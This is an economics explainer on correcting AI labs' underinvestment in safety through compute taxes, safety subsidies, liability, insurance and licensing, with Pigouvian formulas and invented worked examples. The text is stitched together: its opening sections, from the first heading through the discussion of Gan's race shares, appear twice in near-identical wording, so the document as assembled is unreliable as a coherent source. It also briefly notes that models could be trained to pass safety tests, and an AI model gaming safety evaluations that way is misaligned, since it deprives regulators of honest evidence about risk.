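# Subsidising AI safety research or taxing compute when dangerous AI development cannot be taxed directly

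## Why do AI developers spend too little on safety, and what would an ideal tax do?

A government can lower the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes large-scale harm by taxing computing power or subsidising safety research. Economists would normally recommend taxing the harmful activity itself instead, but tax authorities cannot separate the dangerous part of AI development from the rest.

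The reasoning comes from the economics of pollution. A factory owner pays for coal and labour but not for cleaning the soot off the neighbours' washing, so the factory burns more coal than it would if the owner paid for that too. The soot is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) traces the idea to the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 gave industrial smoke as an example of a harmful externality and the spread of knowledge as a beneficial one. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. Whoever pays it faces the full cost of the next unit and, if the rate is right, stops at the level that is best for society.

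AI development creates a small chance of disaster, such as the misuse of a powerful system or a loss of human control over one. The companies that build these systems, which the literature calls labs, would suffer too, but most of the loss would fall on people who had no say in how the labs worked.

### Three uses of compute

A lab's main input is compute, meaning chips and the processing time they supply. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides compute into three uses. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods. Safety research makes models of a given strength less likely to cause harm. The rest of the compute runs finished models that answer questions, write code and do other work for paying customers. All three uses share the same chips, so processing time spent on one is unavailable to the others.

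Gan assumes a lab that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. The little public evidence suggests that customers get less. Anthropic spent 8.95 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including 2.38 billion on serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At least 5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. For safety research, Gan cites an Anthropic estimate of about 6 percent of research compute, based on best-effort labels for a single week.

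Of the three uses, capability research raises the risk, safety research lowers it, and compute for serving customers has little effect. In Gan's equations, the risk rises with the capability of the best model, and safety research builds up knowledge that scales the risk down. A model in use adds some risk every month, but the amount depends on how capable the model is, not on how many chips serve customers.

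### A lab that bears a twentieth of the harm

A small invented case shows what goes wrong. Money is in billions of dollars, and one unit of compute costs 1. A lab uses 15 units for capability research and 1 unit for safety research, and at that split the chance of a disaster is 5 percent. A disaster would do 400 of harm, of which the lab itself would bear 20 in lost business and damages. (The safety share, one unit in sixteen, is close to the Anthropic estimate. Nothing else in the example comes from data.)

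Suppose the lab moves one unit of compute from capability to safety. If the chance of disaster is proportional to the ratio of capability compute to safety compute, that chance falls from 5 percent to 2.3 percent. Expected harm, the chance of disaster times its cost, falls from 20 to 9.3. People outside the lab gain 10.1 of that reduction and the lab gains 0.5, but the lab also loses 1.1 of commercial value because its models are weaker. A lab that maximises its own profit therefore won't make the change, because it would lose about 0.6 overall, even though everyone else would gain 10.1.

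In general notation, a lab chooses capability compute $x$ and safety compute $s$, and pays a price $r$ for each unit. The probability of disaster, $p(x,s)$, rises in $x$ and falls in $s$. Total harm in a disaster is $D$, of which the lab bears the share $\lambda$ (5 percent in the example). Write $B(x)$ for the commercial value of capability research. Customer compute, $i$, stays in the background: if the lab can rent more chips at the going price, its choice of $x$ and $s$ does not affect $i$, and if its stock of chips is fixed, $r$ stands for what a unit would have earned from customers. The lab maximises

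$$B(x) - r(x+s) - \lambda D\,p(x,s).$$

It expands each kind of research until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs, which gives two first-order conditions:

$$B'(x) = r + \lambda D\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}, \qquad -\lambda D\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial s} = r.$$

Society's problem differs in one place, because somebody bears all of $D$:

$$B'(x) = r + D\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}, \qquad -D\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial s} = r.$$

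The outcome that satisfies society's conditions is the first best, the one reached when every external harm and benefit has its exact price. The distance between the two pairs of conditions gives the two quantities on which everything later depends. The external harm of one more unit of capability compute is

$$e_x = (1-\lambda)\,D\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial x},$$

and the external benefit of one more unit of safety compute is

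$$e_s = -(1-\lambda)\,D\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial s}.$$

Both are positive, since $p$ falls in $s$. The lab ignores both, so it does too much capability research and too little safety research.

In the first best, the last dollar spent on safety compute prevents one dollar of expected harm. The lab stops when the last dollar prevents $1/\lambda$ dollars of harm, which is twenty dollars when $\lambda$ is 5 percent. In the example, with a commercial value of $16\ln x$ and a disaster probability of $x/(300s)$, the first best is 12 units of capability compute and 4 units of safety compute, with a 1 percent chance of disaster. That is a fifth less capability compute than the lab would choose, and four times as much safety compute.

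### Does self-interest, or competition, change the picture?

Because $\lambda$ is above zero, a lab has its own reasons to be careful, and in principle these could restrain it considerably. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that each choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. When the danger of running ahead of safety is high enough, both firms racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold each other to a slower pace without government intervention. When the danger is low and the firms discount the future enough, they race permanently. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own lost profits, and they note that firms would find restraint easier to sustain if they also counted some of society's losses. Self-interest can therefore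 limit the danger, but a firm concerned only with its profits will still accept risks that it would refuse if it took $D$ into account.

Competition widens the gap. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which developers' relative performance decides who wins, and each developer's safety investment lowers the risk of a disaster that hits every player. A developer therefore keeps the benefit of winning but shares the benefit of its safety investment with its rivals. (The paper uses "safety tax" to mean the extra cost of deploying a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one, not a government levy.) *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. It also finds that, past a critical market size, firms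 keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence has negative expected value for them.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate two forces that push labs to develop AI too quickly. One is the "hazard externality", which means that each lab bears only part of the danger its speed adds. The other is the contest for commercial leadership. In his illustrative scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to go from systems that automate machine-learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months. To estimate how much each force contributes to the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, Gan removes the two forces in each order and averages the results. The contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap if full-speed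 development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 44 percent if it carries a 25 percent chance.

I would not rely on those shares, because Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes the labs in his model put half their compute into capability research. The contest therefore has to account for whatever the other forces cannot.

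## Why do AI developers spend too little on safety, and what would an ideal tax do?

Governments could tax computing power or subsidise safety research to lower the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes large-scale harm. Economists would normally prefer to tax the harmful activity itself, but these two policies matter because tax authorities cannot separate the dangerous part of AI development from the rest.

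The reasoning comes from the economics of pollution. A factory owner pays for coal and labour but not for the damage soot does to the neighbours' washing, so the factory burns more coal than it would if the owner paid for that too. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea to the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 gave industrial smoke as an example of a harmful externality and the spread of knowledge as a beneficial one. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. Whoever pays it faces the full cost of the next unit and, if the rate is right, stops at the level that is best for society.

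With AI, the harm comparable to soot is the risk of a disaster, such as the misuse of a powerful system or a loss of human control over one. The companies that build these systems, which the literature calls labs, would suffer too, but most of the loss would fall on people who had no say in how the labs worked.

### Three uses of compute

A lab's main input is compute, meaning chips and the processing time they supply. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides compute into three uses. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods. Safety research makes models of a given strength less likely to cause harm. The remaining compute runs finished models for customers, answering questions, writing code and doing other paid work. All three uses share the same chips, so processing time used for one is unavailable to the others.

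Gan assumes a lab that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. The little public evidence suggests that customers can get much less. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent 8.95 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but only 2.38 billion of that on serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At least 5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. For safety, Gan cites an Anthropic estimate of about 6 percent of research compute, based on best-effort labels for a single week.

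In Gan's equations, capability research raises the risk because the danger grows with the capability of the best model. Safety research lowers it by building up knowledge that scales the danger down. Compute used to serve customers is close to neutral, because the risk a model adds each month it is in use depends on its capability and not on how many chips serve customers.

### A lab that bears a twentieth of the harm

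A small invented case shows what goes wrong. Money is in billions of dollars, and one unit of compute costs 1. A lab uses 15 units for capability research and 1 unit for safety research, and at that split the chance of a disaster is 5 percent. A disaster would do 400 of harm, of which the lab itself would bear 20 in lost business and damages. (The safety share, one unit in sixteen, is close to the Anthropic estimate. Nothing else in the example comes from data.)

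Suppose the lab moves one unit of compute from capability to safety. If the chance of disaster is proportional to the ratio of capability compute to safety compute, it falls from 5 percent to 2.3 percent. Expected harm, the chance of disaster times its cost, drops from 20 to 9.3. People outside the lab gain 10.1 of that reduction and the lab gains 0.5. But the lab also loses 1.1 of commercial value because its models are weaker, which leaves it about 0.6 worse off. A lab that maximises its own profit therefore won't move the unit, even though the move would be worth 10.1 to everyone else.

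In general notation, a lab chooses capability compute $x$ and safety compute $s$, and pays a price $r$ for each unit. The probability of disaster, $p(x,s)$, rises in $x$ and falls in $s$. Total harm in a disaster is $D$, of which the lab bears the share $\lambda$ (5 percent in the example). Write $B(x)$ for the commercial value of capability research. Customer compute, $i$, stays in the background. If the lab can rent more chips at the going price, its choice of $x$ and $s$ does not affect $i$; if its stock of chips is fixed, $r$ stands for what a unit would have earned from customers. The lab maximises

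$$B(x) - r(x+s) - \lambda D\,p(x,s).$$

It expands each kind of research until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs, which gives two first-order conditions:

$$B'(x) = r + \lambda D\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}, \qquad -\lambda D\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial s} = r.$$

Society's conditions differ in one respect, because somebody bears all of $D$:

$$B'(x) = r + D\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}, \qquad -D\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial s} = r.$$

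The allocation that satisfies society's conditions is the first best, the outcome when every external harm and benefit has its exact price. The distance between the two pairs of conditions defines two quantities. The external harm of one more unit of capability compute is

$$e_x = (1-\lambda)\,D\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial x},$$

and the external benefit of one more unit of safety compute is

$$e_s = -(1-\lambda)\,D\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial s}.$$

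Both are positive, since $p$ falls as $s$ rises. The lab ignores both, so it does too much capability research and too little safety research given the risk it creates.

The safety condition shows how large the shortfall can be. Safety compute is socially optimal when the last dollar spent on it prevents one dollar of expected harm, but the lab stops when the last dollar still prevents $1/\lambda$ dollars of expected harm, which is twenty dollars when $\lambda$ is 5 percent. In the example, with a commercial value of $16\ln x$ and a disaster probability of $x/(300s)$, the first best is 12 units of capability compute and 4 units of safety compute, which gives a 1 percent chance of disaster. Compared with the lab's choice, the first best has a fifth less capability compute and four times as much safety compute.

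### Self-interest and competition

Because $\lambda$ is above zero, a lab has its own reasons to be careful, and in principle these could make it much more cautious. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that each choose how fast to develop while safety advances at a fixed rate. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. When the danger of running ahead of safety is high enough, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold each other to a slower pace without government intervention. When the danger is low, they race perpetually. The model assumes that firms count only their own lost profits, but Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of society's losses. So a lab may slow down to protect its own profits, but it will still accept risks that it would refuse if it had to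 bear all of $D$.

Competition discourages developers from spending on safety. In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), relative performance decides which developer wins a race. The winner keeps the gains from winning, while safety investment lowers the risk of a disaster that would hit every player. (The paper's "safety tax" is the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent unaligned one, not a government levy.) *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Past a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence has negative expected value for them.

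*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) tries to separate how much of the problem comes from the externality and how much from the race. In its illustrative scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from systems that automate machine-learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months. The labs move faster than this because each bears only part of the danger its speed adds and each wants the commercial prize. The prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between the race and the common rule if full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 44 percent if it carries a 25 percent chance. These shares are averages over the order in which Gan removes the two causes.

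Those shares should be treated with some caution, because Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes his labs put half their compute into capability research. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other forces do not explain. His common rule also includes only the labs' own stakes, not losses to the public, which are most of $D$. The race still affects the size of an ideal tax. Part of what a racing lab earns from $x$ is business taken from rivals, which is no gain to society. Since $e_x$ covers only the disaster, a complete tax would add that part to it. Pigou's other example, discoveries that spread to other firms, would lower the tax because the lab does not collect that benefit.

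### Two routes to the first best

One option is for the government to tax the lab $(1-\lambda)D\,p(x,s)$, the part of expected harm that falls on others. The lab already bears the rest, so it now faces all of $D\,p(x,s)$. Its problem becomes the same as society's, and it chooses the socially optimal $x$ and $s$. The government needs to know $p$ and $D$, but not what capability research is worth to the lab. In the example, the annual tax would be 19 at the lab's original allocation and 3.8 at the first best.

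The lab owes this charge whether or not a disaster happens. Under ordinary legal liability, it would pay only after a disaster, when it may have no money left, and limited liability caps what its owners can lose.

The other route prices the two inputs separately, with a tax of $e_x$ on each unit of capability compute and a subsidy of $e_s$ on each unit of safety compute. The lab's conditions become

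$$B'(x) = r + \lambda D\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} + e_x, \qquad -\lambda D\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial s} + e_s = r,$$

and substituting the definitions of $e_x$ and $e_s$ turns them into society's conditions. The rates have to take their values at the first best, which can be far from their values today. In the example the right tax is 0.32 per unit of capability compute, or about a third of the price of the compute. At the lab's original allocation $e_x$ is 1.27, four times as much, because so little safety research stands between capability and disaster. A government that set the tax by the harm it sees at the start would cut capability research too far.

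The subsidy rate $e_s$ equals $(1-\lambda)r$, because society's condition at the first best makes $-D\,\partial p/\partial s$ equal to $r$. If the lab bears 5 percent of the harm, the government pays 95 percent of the price of the lab's safety compute. In the example, the tax raises 3.8, which exactly covers the cost of the subsidy. The two amounts match because risk is assumed to depend only on the ratio of $x$ to $s$. Another risk function would leave a surplus or a deficit.

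Economists disagree about how much even a well-informed government could achieve with such a tax, and one group has changed its answer. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) described Pigouvian taxes that deliver the efficient allocation, but warned of practical difficulties when developers have limited liability or hold different beliefs about the risk. In a May 2026 version, they conclude that such taxes do not achieve this first-best outcome, because beliefs differ and the regulator cannot observe what developers expect. Beliefs matter because the share $\lambda$ restrains a lab only through the lab's own estimate of $p$, so a regulator who cannot see that estimate does not know how much restraint the tax has to add.

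### A tax on capability research alone

A tax on the dangerous input $x$ is not enough, because the tax does not appear in the lab's safety condition. Whatever the rate, the lab buys safety compute only until the last dollar prevents $1/\lambda$ dollars of harm. The table applies this to the example, where net benefit means the commercial value of the research minus the cost of compute and all expected harm.

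| Policy | Capability compute | Safety compute | Chance of disaster | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 1 | 5% | 7.3 |
| Tax of 0.32 on capability compute | 11.5 | 0.9 | 4.4% | 9.2 |
| Best possible tax on capability compute alone (0.86) | 8.2 | 0.7 | 3.7% | 9.9 |
| Tax of 0.32 and safety subsidy of 0.95 | 12 | 4 | 1% | 19.8 |

Taxing capability research also reduces safety compute, because less capability research leaves less danger for safety work to remove. This result depends on the risk function; under another one, the lab might buy more safety compute, though still too little. The best tax on capability alone cuts capability research well below the first-best level, yet captures only about a fifth of the possible gain. A subsidy is also needed, because no tax on capability gives the lab a reason to count what its safety research is worth to other people.

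In practice a government can tax neither expected harm nor $x$, because it cannot measure the harm reliably or see which chips are doing capability research. It can measure total compute, $x+s+i$, and pay for research that it judges to be about safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) argues that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the cases he considers. He ends by asking whether to tax GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, and use the revenue to fund safety research. A tax on all compute makes $s$ and $i$ more expensive along with $x$, while a subsidy for $s$ leaves $e_x$ unpriced. Should the government subsidise $s$, tax all compute, or do both?

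## Why can the dangerous part of AI development not be taxed directly?

The most direct tax on danger would be a bill for the damage after a disaster. Nobody would have to estimate probabilities beforehand, and a lab that expected to pay for all the damage would be as careful as society wants. But a lab can pay only what it owns. Suppose in the example that the government bills the lab for the 380 of harm that falls on other people, and the lab has 100 left to pay with. The lab would also lose 20 without the bill, so it plans for a total loss of 120. It chooses 13.7 units of capability compute and 2.3 units of safety compute, which cuts the chance of disaster from 5 percent to 1.9 percent. Even a bill that the lab can only partly pay would therefore help, though the risk would remain above the first best of 1 percent.

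Liability would help far less if the disaster were larger, because a lab cannot lose more than its assets. With harm of 40,000 instead of 400, the lab would still lose only 120 and would still accept a 1.9 percent chance of disaster, while the first-best chance would fall to about 0.04 percent. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that policymakers often prefer penalties after the fact, but they make an exception for harm so large that nobody could compensate for it. Guerreiro and colleagues point out another problem, which is that a regulator may struggle to measure the damage or trace it to one model or developer.

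### A charge on expected harm

A government can charge a lab in advance for harm that the lab could not pay for afterwards. The lab in the example can afford the charge on expected harm described earlier. But the government has to know $p$ to set that charge, and it has no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate $p$. Experts also disagree about the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, with Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who think such fears are overblown. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

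Errors in the government's risk estimate cause errors in the charge. If the estimate is a tenth of the true risk at every combination of $x$ and $s$, the lab in the example ends up with a 2.9 percent chance of disaster. If the estimate is ten times the true risk, the lab cuts capability compute to 6.7 units, a little over half the first-best amount.

Developers may also disagree with the regulator, and Guerreiro and colleagues build their argument on this. In the May 2026 version of their paper, a single developer has already designed an algorithm and decides how widely to release it over two periods. Each user benefits, but each also does a little harm to all $N$ households, for example by helping to spread false information. Let $v$ be the price a user will pay, and let $h$ be the regulator's estimate of the harm that one more user does to one household. The developer has its own estimate,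 $\hat h$, and suffers $\chi$ times as much as a household does. In this simplified notation, one more user is worth

$$v-(N+\chi)h \ \text{ to society, and } \ v-\chi\hat h \ \text{ to the developer.}$$

If the government bills the developer afterwards for the harm to households, the developer expects to pay $N\hat h$ per user, so a user is now worth $v-(N+\chi)\hat h$ to it. The developer makes the socially optimal choice if its estimate of the harm matches society's. Guerreiro and colleagues assume, however, that developers are more optimistic than society. A developer who expects no harm at all expects no bill, and releases the algorithm however dangerous the regulator thinks it is. Similarly, in the lab example, a lab that could pay every claim in full would still settle at a 3.5 percent chance of disaster if it believed the risk was a tenth of its true size.

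An advance charge of $Nh$ per user removes most of this problem, because the developer pays according to the regulator's estimate whatever it believes itself. The only remaining error concerns the developer's own share of the harm. To correct it, the tax per user has to be

$$Nh+\chi(h-\hat h).$$

The regulator cannot observe $\hat h$, and a developer asked to report it will pretend to be pessimistic, because pessimism lowers the tax. But the correction for $\hat h$ is tiny, at most one part in 100 million of the tax if $\chi$ is 1 and there are 100 million households. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a tax can get the final release decision right without the regulator knowing the developer's beliefs. The regulator sets the tax at zero if it estimates that the algorithm is beneficial, and otherwise takes all the revenue.

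Private beliefs matter more in the first period, when the developer decides how many people to include in a trial release (beta test). A test exposes people to harm now but may show whether a full release is safe. Optimistic developers expect good news, so they value the test more and want a larger one. A flat tax per user can be right only on average, so some developers will still test on too many people and others on too few.

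### Testing and approval instead of a tax

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage alternative. In the first stage, the regulator compares the value of the algorithm with its expected harm. If the value is greater, the developer may release it to everyone. Otherwise the regulator allows only a beta test and caps its size. In the second stage, the regulator uses the test results to update its estimate and either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm.

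The cap comes from weighing what one more tester adds to knowledge against the harm done in the test. A test on $\mu$ people produces useful information with probability $(\mu/\kappa)^{\alpha}$, where $\kappa$ is the number of people that makes success certain and $\alpha$, which is below 1, makes each additional tester less informative than the last. The best size is

$$\mu^{*}=\kappa\left(\frac{\alpha\Lambda N}{\kappa}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}},$$

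up to a maximum of $\kappa$. Here $\Lambda$ is the expected later gain from a successful test divided by the immediate net cost of one more tester. To take invented numbers, let $\kappa$ be 10,000, $\alpha$ one half and $\Lambda N/\kappa$ equal to 1. The regulator then wants 2,500 testers, which gives an even chance of learning something. A developer whose own ratio is twice as high wants all 10,000.

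The regulator does not need to know which developers are optimistic. Every developer in the model bears less of the harm than society does and is at least as optimistic, so each would choose a test larger than $\mu^{*}$, and the cap binds on all of them. The rule also does not depend on whether the developer could pay for a disaster, because it requires no payment.

Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that this policy reaches the first best and taxes do not, but they compare it with a flat tax per user. They acknowledge that a tax schedule that confiscates the developer's revenue whenever the developer departs from $\mu^{*}$ would do just as well. The regulator still needs its own estimate of the harm, $h$, although under the two-stage rule it does not need to know the developer's estimate.

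Their conclusion has also depended on which decisions the model includes. In the September 2024 version, Guerreiro and colleagues let the developer choose how far to go beyond existing technology, and the further it went, the more uncertain the harm became. Testing and approval was then only second best, because developers could still build algorithms that were too risky. The regulator could threaten to reject anything beyond the socially optimal level, but the threat was not credible, because once an algorithm existed, the regulator would want to approve it if it was worth having. But an advance tax worked even when developers had limited liability, provided that they shared the regulator's beliefs.

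In the March 2025 version, Guerreiro and colleagues removed the choice of how ambitious to be and made the size of the test matter. Testing and approval now reached the first best, but the advance tax failed under limited liability, because a developer whose tax bill is capped at its revenue pays too little for testing and tests on too many people. The May 2026 version keeps these results and adds $\chi$, which lets the developer's own exposure vary. It also cites an example of limited release, Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026, which restricted access to the Claude Mythos model while the company learned about the model's risks.

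The choice dropped in 2025 is the closest thing to capability research in any version. The later papers therefore make a good case for testing finished models, but they do not show that approval rules would correct how labs divide their effort between capability and safety. A model can also be dangerous before release. Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers or insiders could steal an unreleased model and run it themselves.

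### Why not tax capability research?

Capability research, $x$, is hard to tax directly because someone has to decide what counts as $x$, and the same staff, chips and methods often serve both capability and safety research. If $x$ could be taxed, the government would set a rate and leave the lab to respond, without having to estimate the harm from each model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, can make a model refuse dangerous requests and also make it more useful to customers. People compare a model's answers, and the lab trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Guerreiro and colleagues list the method among labs' efforts to make their systems safe, while Sastry and colleagues list it among the enhancements that follow a model's main training. Both classifications are reasonable. Searching a model for weaknesses also has two uses, because the lab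 can use the findings to prevent misuse or to improve the product.

A tax inspector would have to classify each such project as either capability or safety work. At the first-best rates in the example, a unit of capability compute costs the lab 1.32 after tax, while a unit of safety compute costs 0.05 after the subsidy. The lab would therefore have a strong reason to relabel capability work as safety work, since doing so would cut the cost of its compute by 96 percent.

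### Why compute became the proxy

A government that can't tax the dangerous input can tax something that usually accompanies it. Sastry and colleagues compare compute with the other inputs to AI on four properties that make an input easier to govern.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
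| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Made by few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

Each of these properties would help a tax authority, although Sastry and colleagues were not designing a tax. Large clusters of AI chips are easy to detect because they fill industrial buildings and draw a lot of power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Compute is excludable because whoever holds the chips can cut off a user who has not paid. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications. A few firms dominate key stages of the supply chain, which gives the government convenient places to collect the tax. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the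 only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

The tax could also leave ordinary computing untaxed. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were high-end AI chips for data centres.

None of these properties shows whether a chip is doing dangerous work. A tax authority that finds a data centre still doesn't know which models run there, or even how much of the work is AI. Much of the work may be running finished models for customers. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Nvidia that running finished models accounted for 80 to 90 percent of AI computing, and one from Amazon's cloud business of 90 percent. Those estimates date from 2021 or earlier and cover many kinds of company. In Anthropic's 2026 accounts, by contrast, about 27 percent of compute and infrastructure spending is for serving paying customers. A flat compute tax would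 therefore fall mainly on research at some companies and mainly on serving customers at others.

Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and danger. If a new training method halves the compute needed to reach some level of capability, it also halves the tax on an equally dangerous model, unless the government raises the rate per unit of compute. Sastry and colleagues expect progress in both hardware and software to make controls on compute less effective over time.

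Some dangerous systems need little compute. Sastry and colleagues give the example of specialised AI for military use. Anyone who obtains the trained parameters of a large model, whether published or stolen, also avoids the cost of training it. A compute tax therefore falls mainly on the original developer and hardly at all on the person who runs a copy.

### Can a tax authority tell training from customer service?

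Cloud companies hold much of the information that a basic compute tax would need. According to Sastry and colleagues, these companies' readily available records include chip hours, chip types and how the chips connect. Sastry and colleagues also discuss, as one policy option, an international chip registry, which would extend the count to chips that labs own. A tax authority could then estimate $x+s+i$ without reading anyone's data.

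In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers who bought enough compute to train a model with $10^{26}$ operations. Sastry and colleagues estimated that this much compute would cost at least 100 million dollars. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

It is harder to distinguish training a model from serving customers with it. A large training run connects thousands of chips over fast links, whereas one copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen, so the pattern of chip use gives some evidence of which is happening. But a popular service runs many copies at once, and a lab can train a model on a cluster one month and serve customers from it the next.

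Labs also run finished models for research, for instance to write code or generate training examples. A chip does the same work whether a model is writing code for the lab's engineers or for a customer. Anthropic's accounts group the company's own use of its models with training and research, but someone who monitored only the chips could not distinguish that use from customer use.

Those accounts suggest a better method. Anthropic was able to report how much it spent on serving paying customers, so a tax authority could ask labs for audited figures and exempt that spending. The figures would be less reliable once a tax depended on them, but auditors could compare them with sales. No comparable check exists for safety research, because it isn't sold to customers.

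Future chips might provide better evidence. Sastry and colleagues describe technology that would let a regulator learn whether a computation followed the rules, perhaps as a single yes or no, without seeing anything else. They leave open whether the technology would be feasible and secure. Even if it worked, someone would still have to write a rule that distinguished capability research from safety research.

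### Data, staff and revenue

Data is a weaker tax base than compute because people can copy it at almost no cost and use it in several places at once. A tax per purchased dataset would encourage labs to generate their own data. A tax per word processed would require access to training runs, and the need for that same access makes capability research hard to tax.

Staff look easier to tax because employers already report wages; the low score in the table is for measuring talent, which is harder than measuring payroll. But a payroll tax would fall on safety researchers as well as capability researchers, and labs could avoid part of it by using AI to do more of the work.

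Revenue is easy to measure, but a tax on it would come late. A lab can spend years on capability research before it sells anything, and one that keeps its best models for internal use might never pay. Even if all of a lab's revenue came from its capability research, a revenue tax would make that research less profitable but would give the lab no new reason to buy safety compute. In the example, such a tax could do no better than the best tax on capability compute alone.

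### Rough taxes, insurance and licences

One objection is that a tax on expected harm does not have to be exact to be useful, and the example strongly supports this. The tax still raises the net benefit to society from 7.3 to 15.1 when the estimate of harm is ten times too low, and to 13.6 when it is ten times too high. Both are well above the 9.9 that the best possible tax on capability compute alone achieves.

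The rough tax does so well because the lab pays less whenever it makes its systems safer. In the example, the government misjudges the size of the risk but knows exactly how safety research changes it. A real regulator would have to estimate that effect from tests, which a lab could train its models to pass. If the tax did not respond to real improvements in safety, most of its advantage would disappear. A rough tax on expected harm is worth trying where tests can show that a precaution works, as with a safeguard against a known kind of misuse. It is much less promising for dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for.

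Under mandatory insurance, a company with its own money at stake would estimate the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues include such insurance among the tools that work before harm occurs and so are less weakened by limited liability. The lab pays a premium in advance, based on the insurer's estimate of the risk rather than the lab's more optimistic one. In the example, mandatory cover of 100 would reduce the chance of disaster to 1.9 percent even if the lab had no assets, provided the insurer judged the risk correctly and lowered the premium when the lab did more safety research.

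But insurers also have limited capital, so they cannot cover a disaster that would bankrupt them. They may not want to cover smaller risks either. Guerreiro and colleagues cite recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI from corporate liability policies. Governments could require insurance for harms small enough for insurers to cover, but this would do little about the largest catastrophes.

Licensing does not depend on anyone's ability to pay, and it has precedents. Britain's financial regulator began letting firms test products on limited groups of customers in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted such schemes, known as regulatory sandboxes. A bad financial product can usually be withdrawn. But if an AI release cannot be reversed, test results would come too late to use, and Guerreiro and colleagues' two-stage rule reduces to a single decision. The regulator must then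 approve or forbid the release based on its initial estimate of the harm, which raises the same measurement problem as the tax.

Approval also takes skilled staff. The European Union's AI Act provides for sandboxes, but Ahern (2025) finds in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that member states face considerable challenges in building the capacity to run them.

A government could intervene earlier by requiring a licence for training runs above a compute threshold. This would come closer to controlling $x$ than a rule about release, and it could stop a project that no tax would deter. But a licence does not change what the lab gains from safety research, so a licensed lab would still buy too little safety compute unless the licence specified how much to buy. The regulator would then have to decide which of the lab's work counted as safety research.

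## What does economic theory recommend when the ideal tax is missing?

In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result about this problem in *The General Theory of Second Best*. An economy reaches the first best only if it meets a long list of conditions, most of which require a price to equal the full cost of one more unit. If something stops the economy from meeting one of these conditions, the best outcome it can still reach is called the second best, and meeting the other conditions, even where possible, is in general no longer the best policy.

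If a city could charge drivers for the congestion they cause, train fares would ideally cover the cost of carrying one more passenger. Without a congestion charge, the city may do better to set fares below that cost, because cheaper trains draw some drivers off the roads.

Until then, economists had commonly advised governments to correct whichever prices they could and leave the rest alone. The theorem showed that this advice does not hold in general, but provided no simple rule to replace it.

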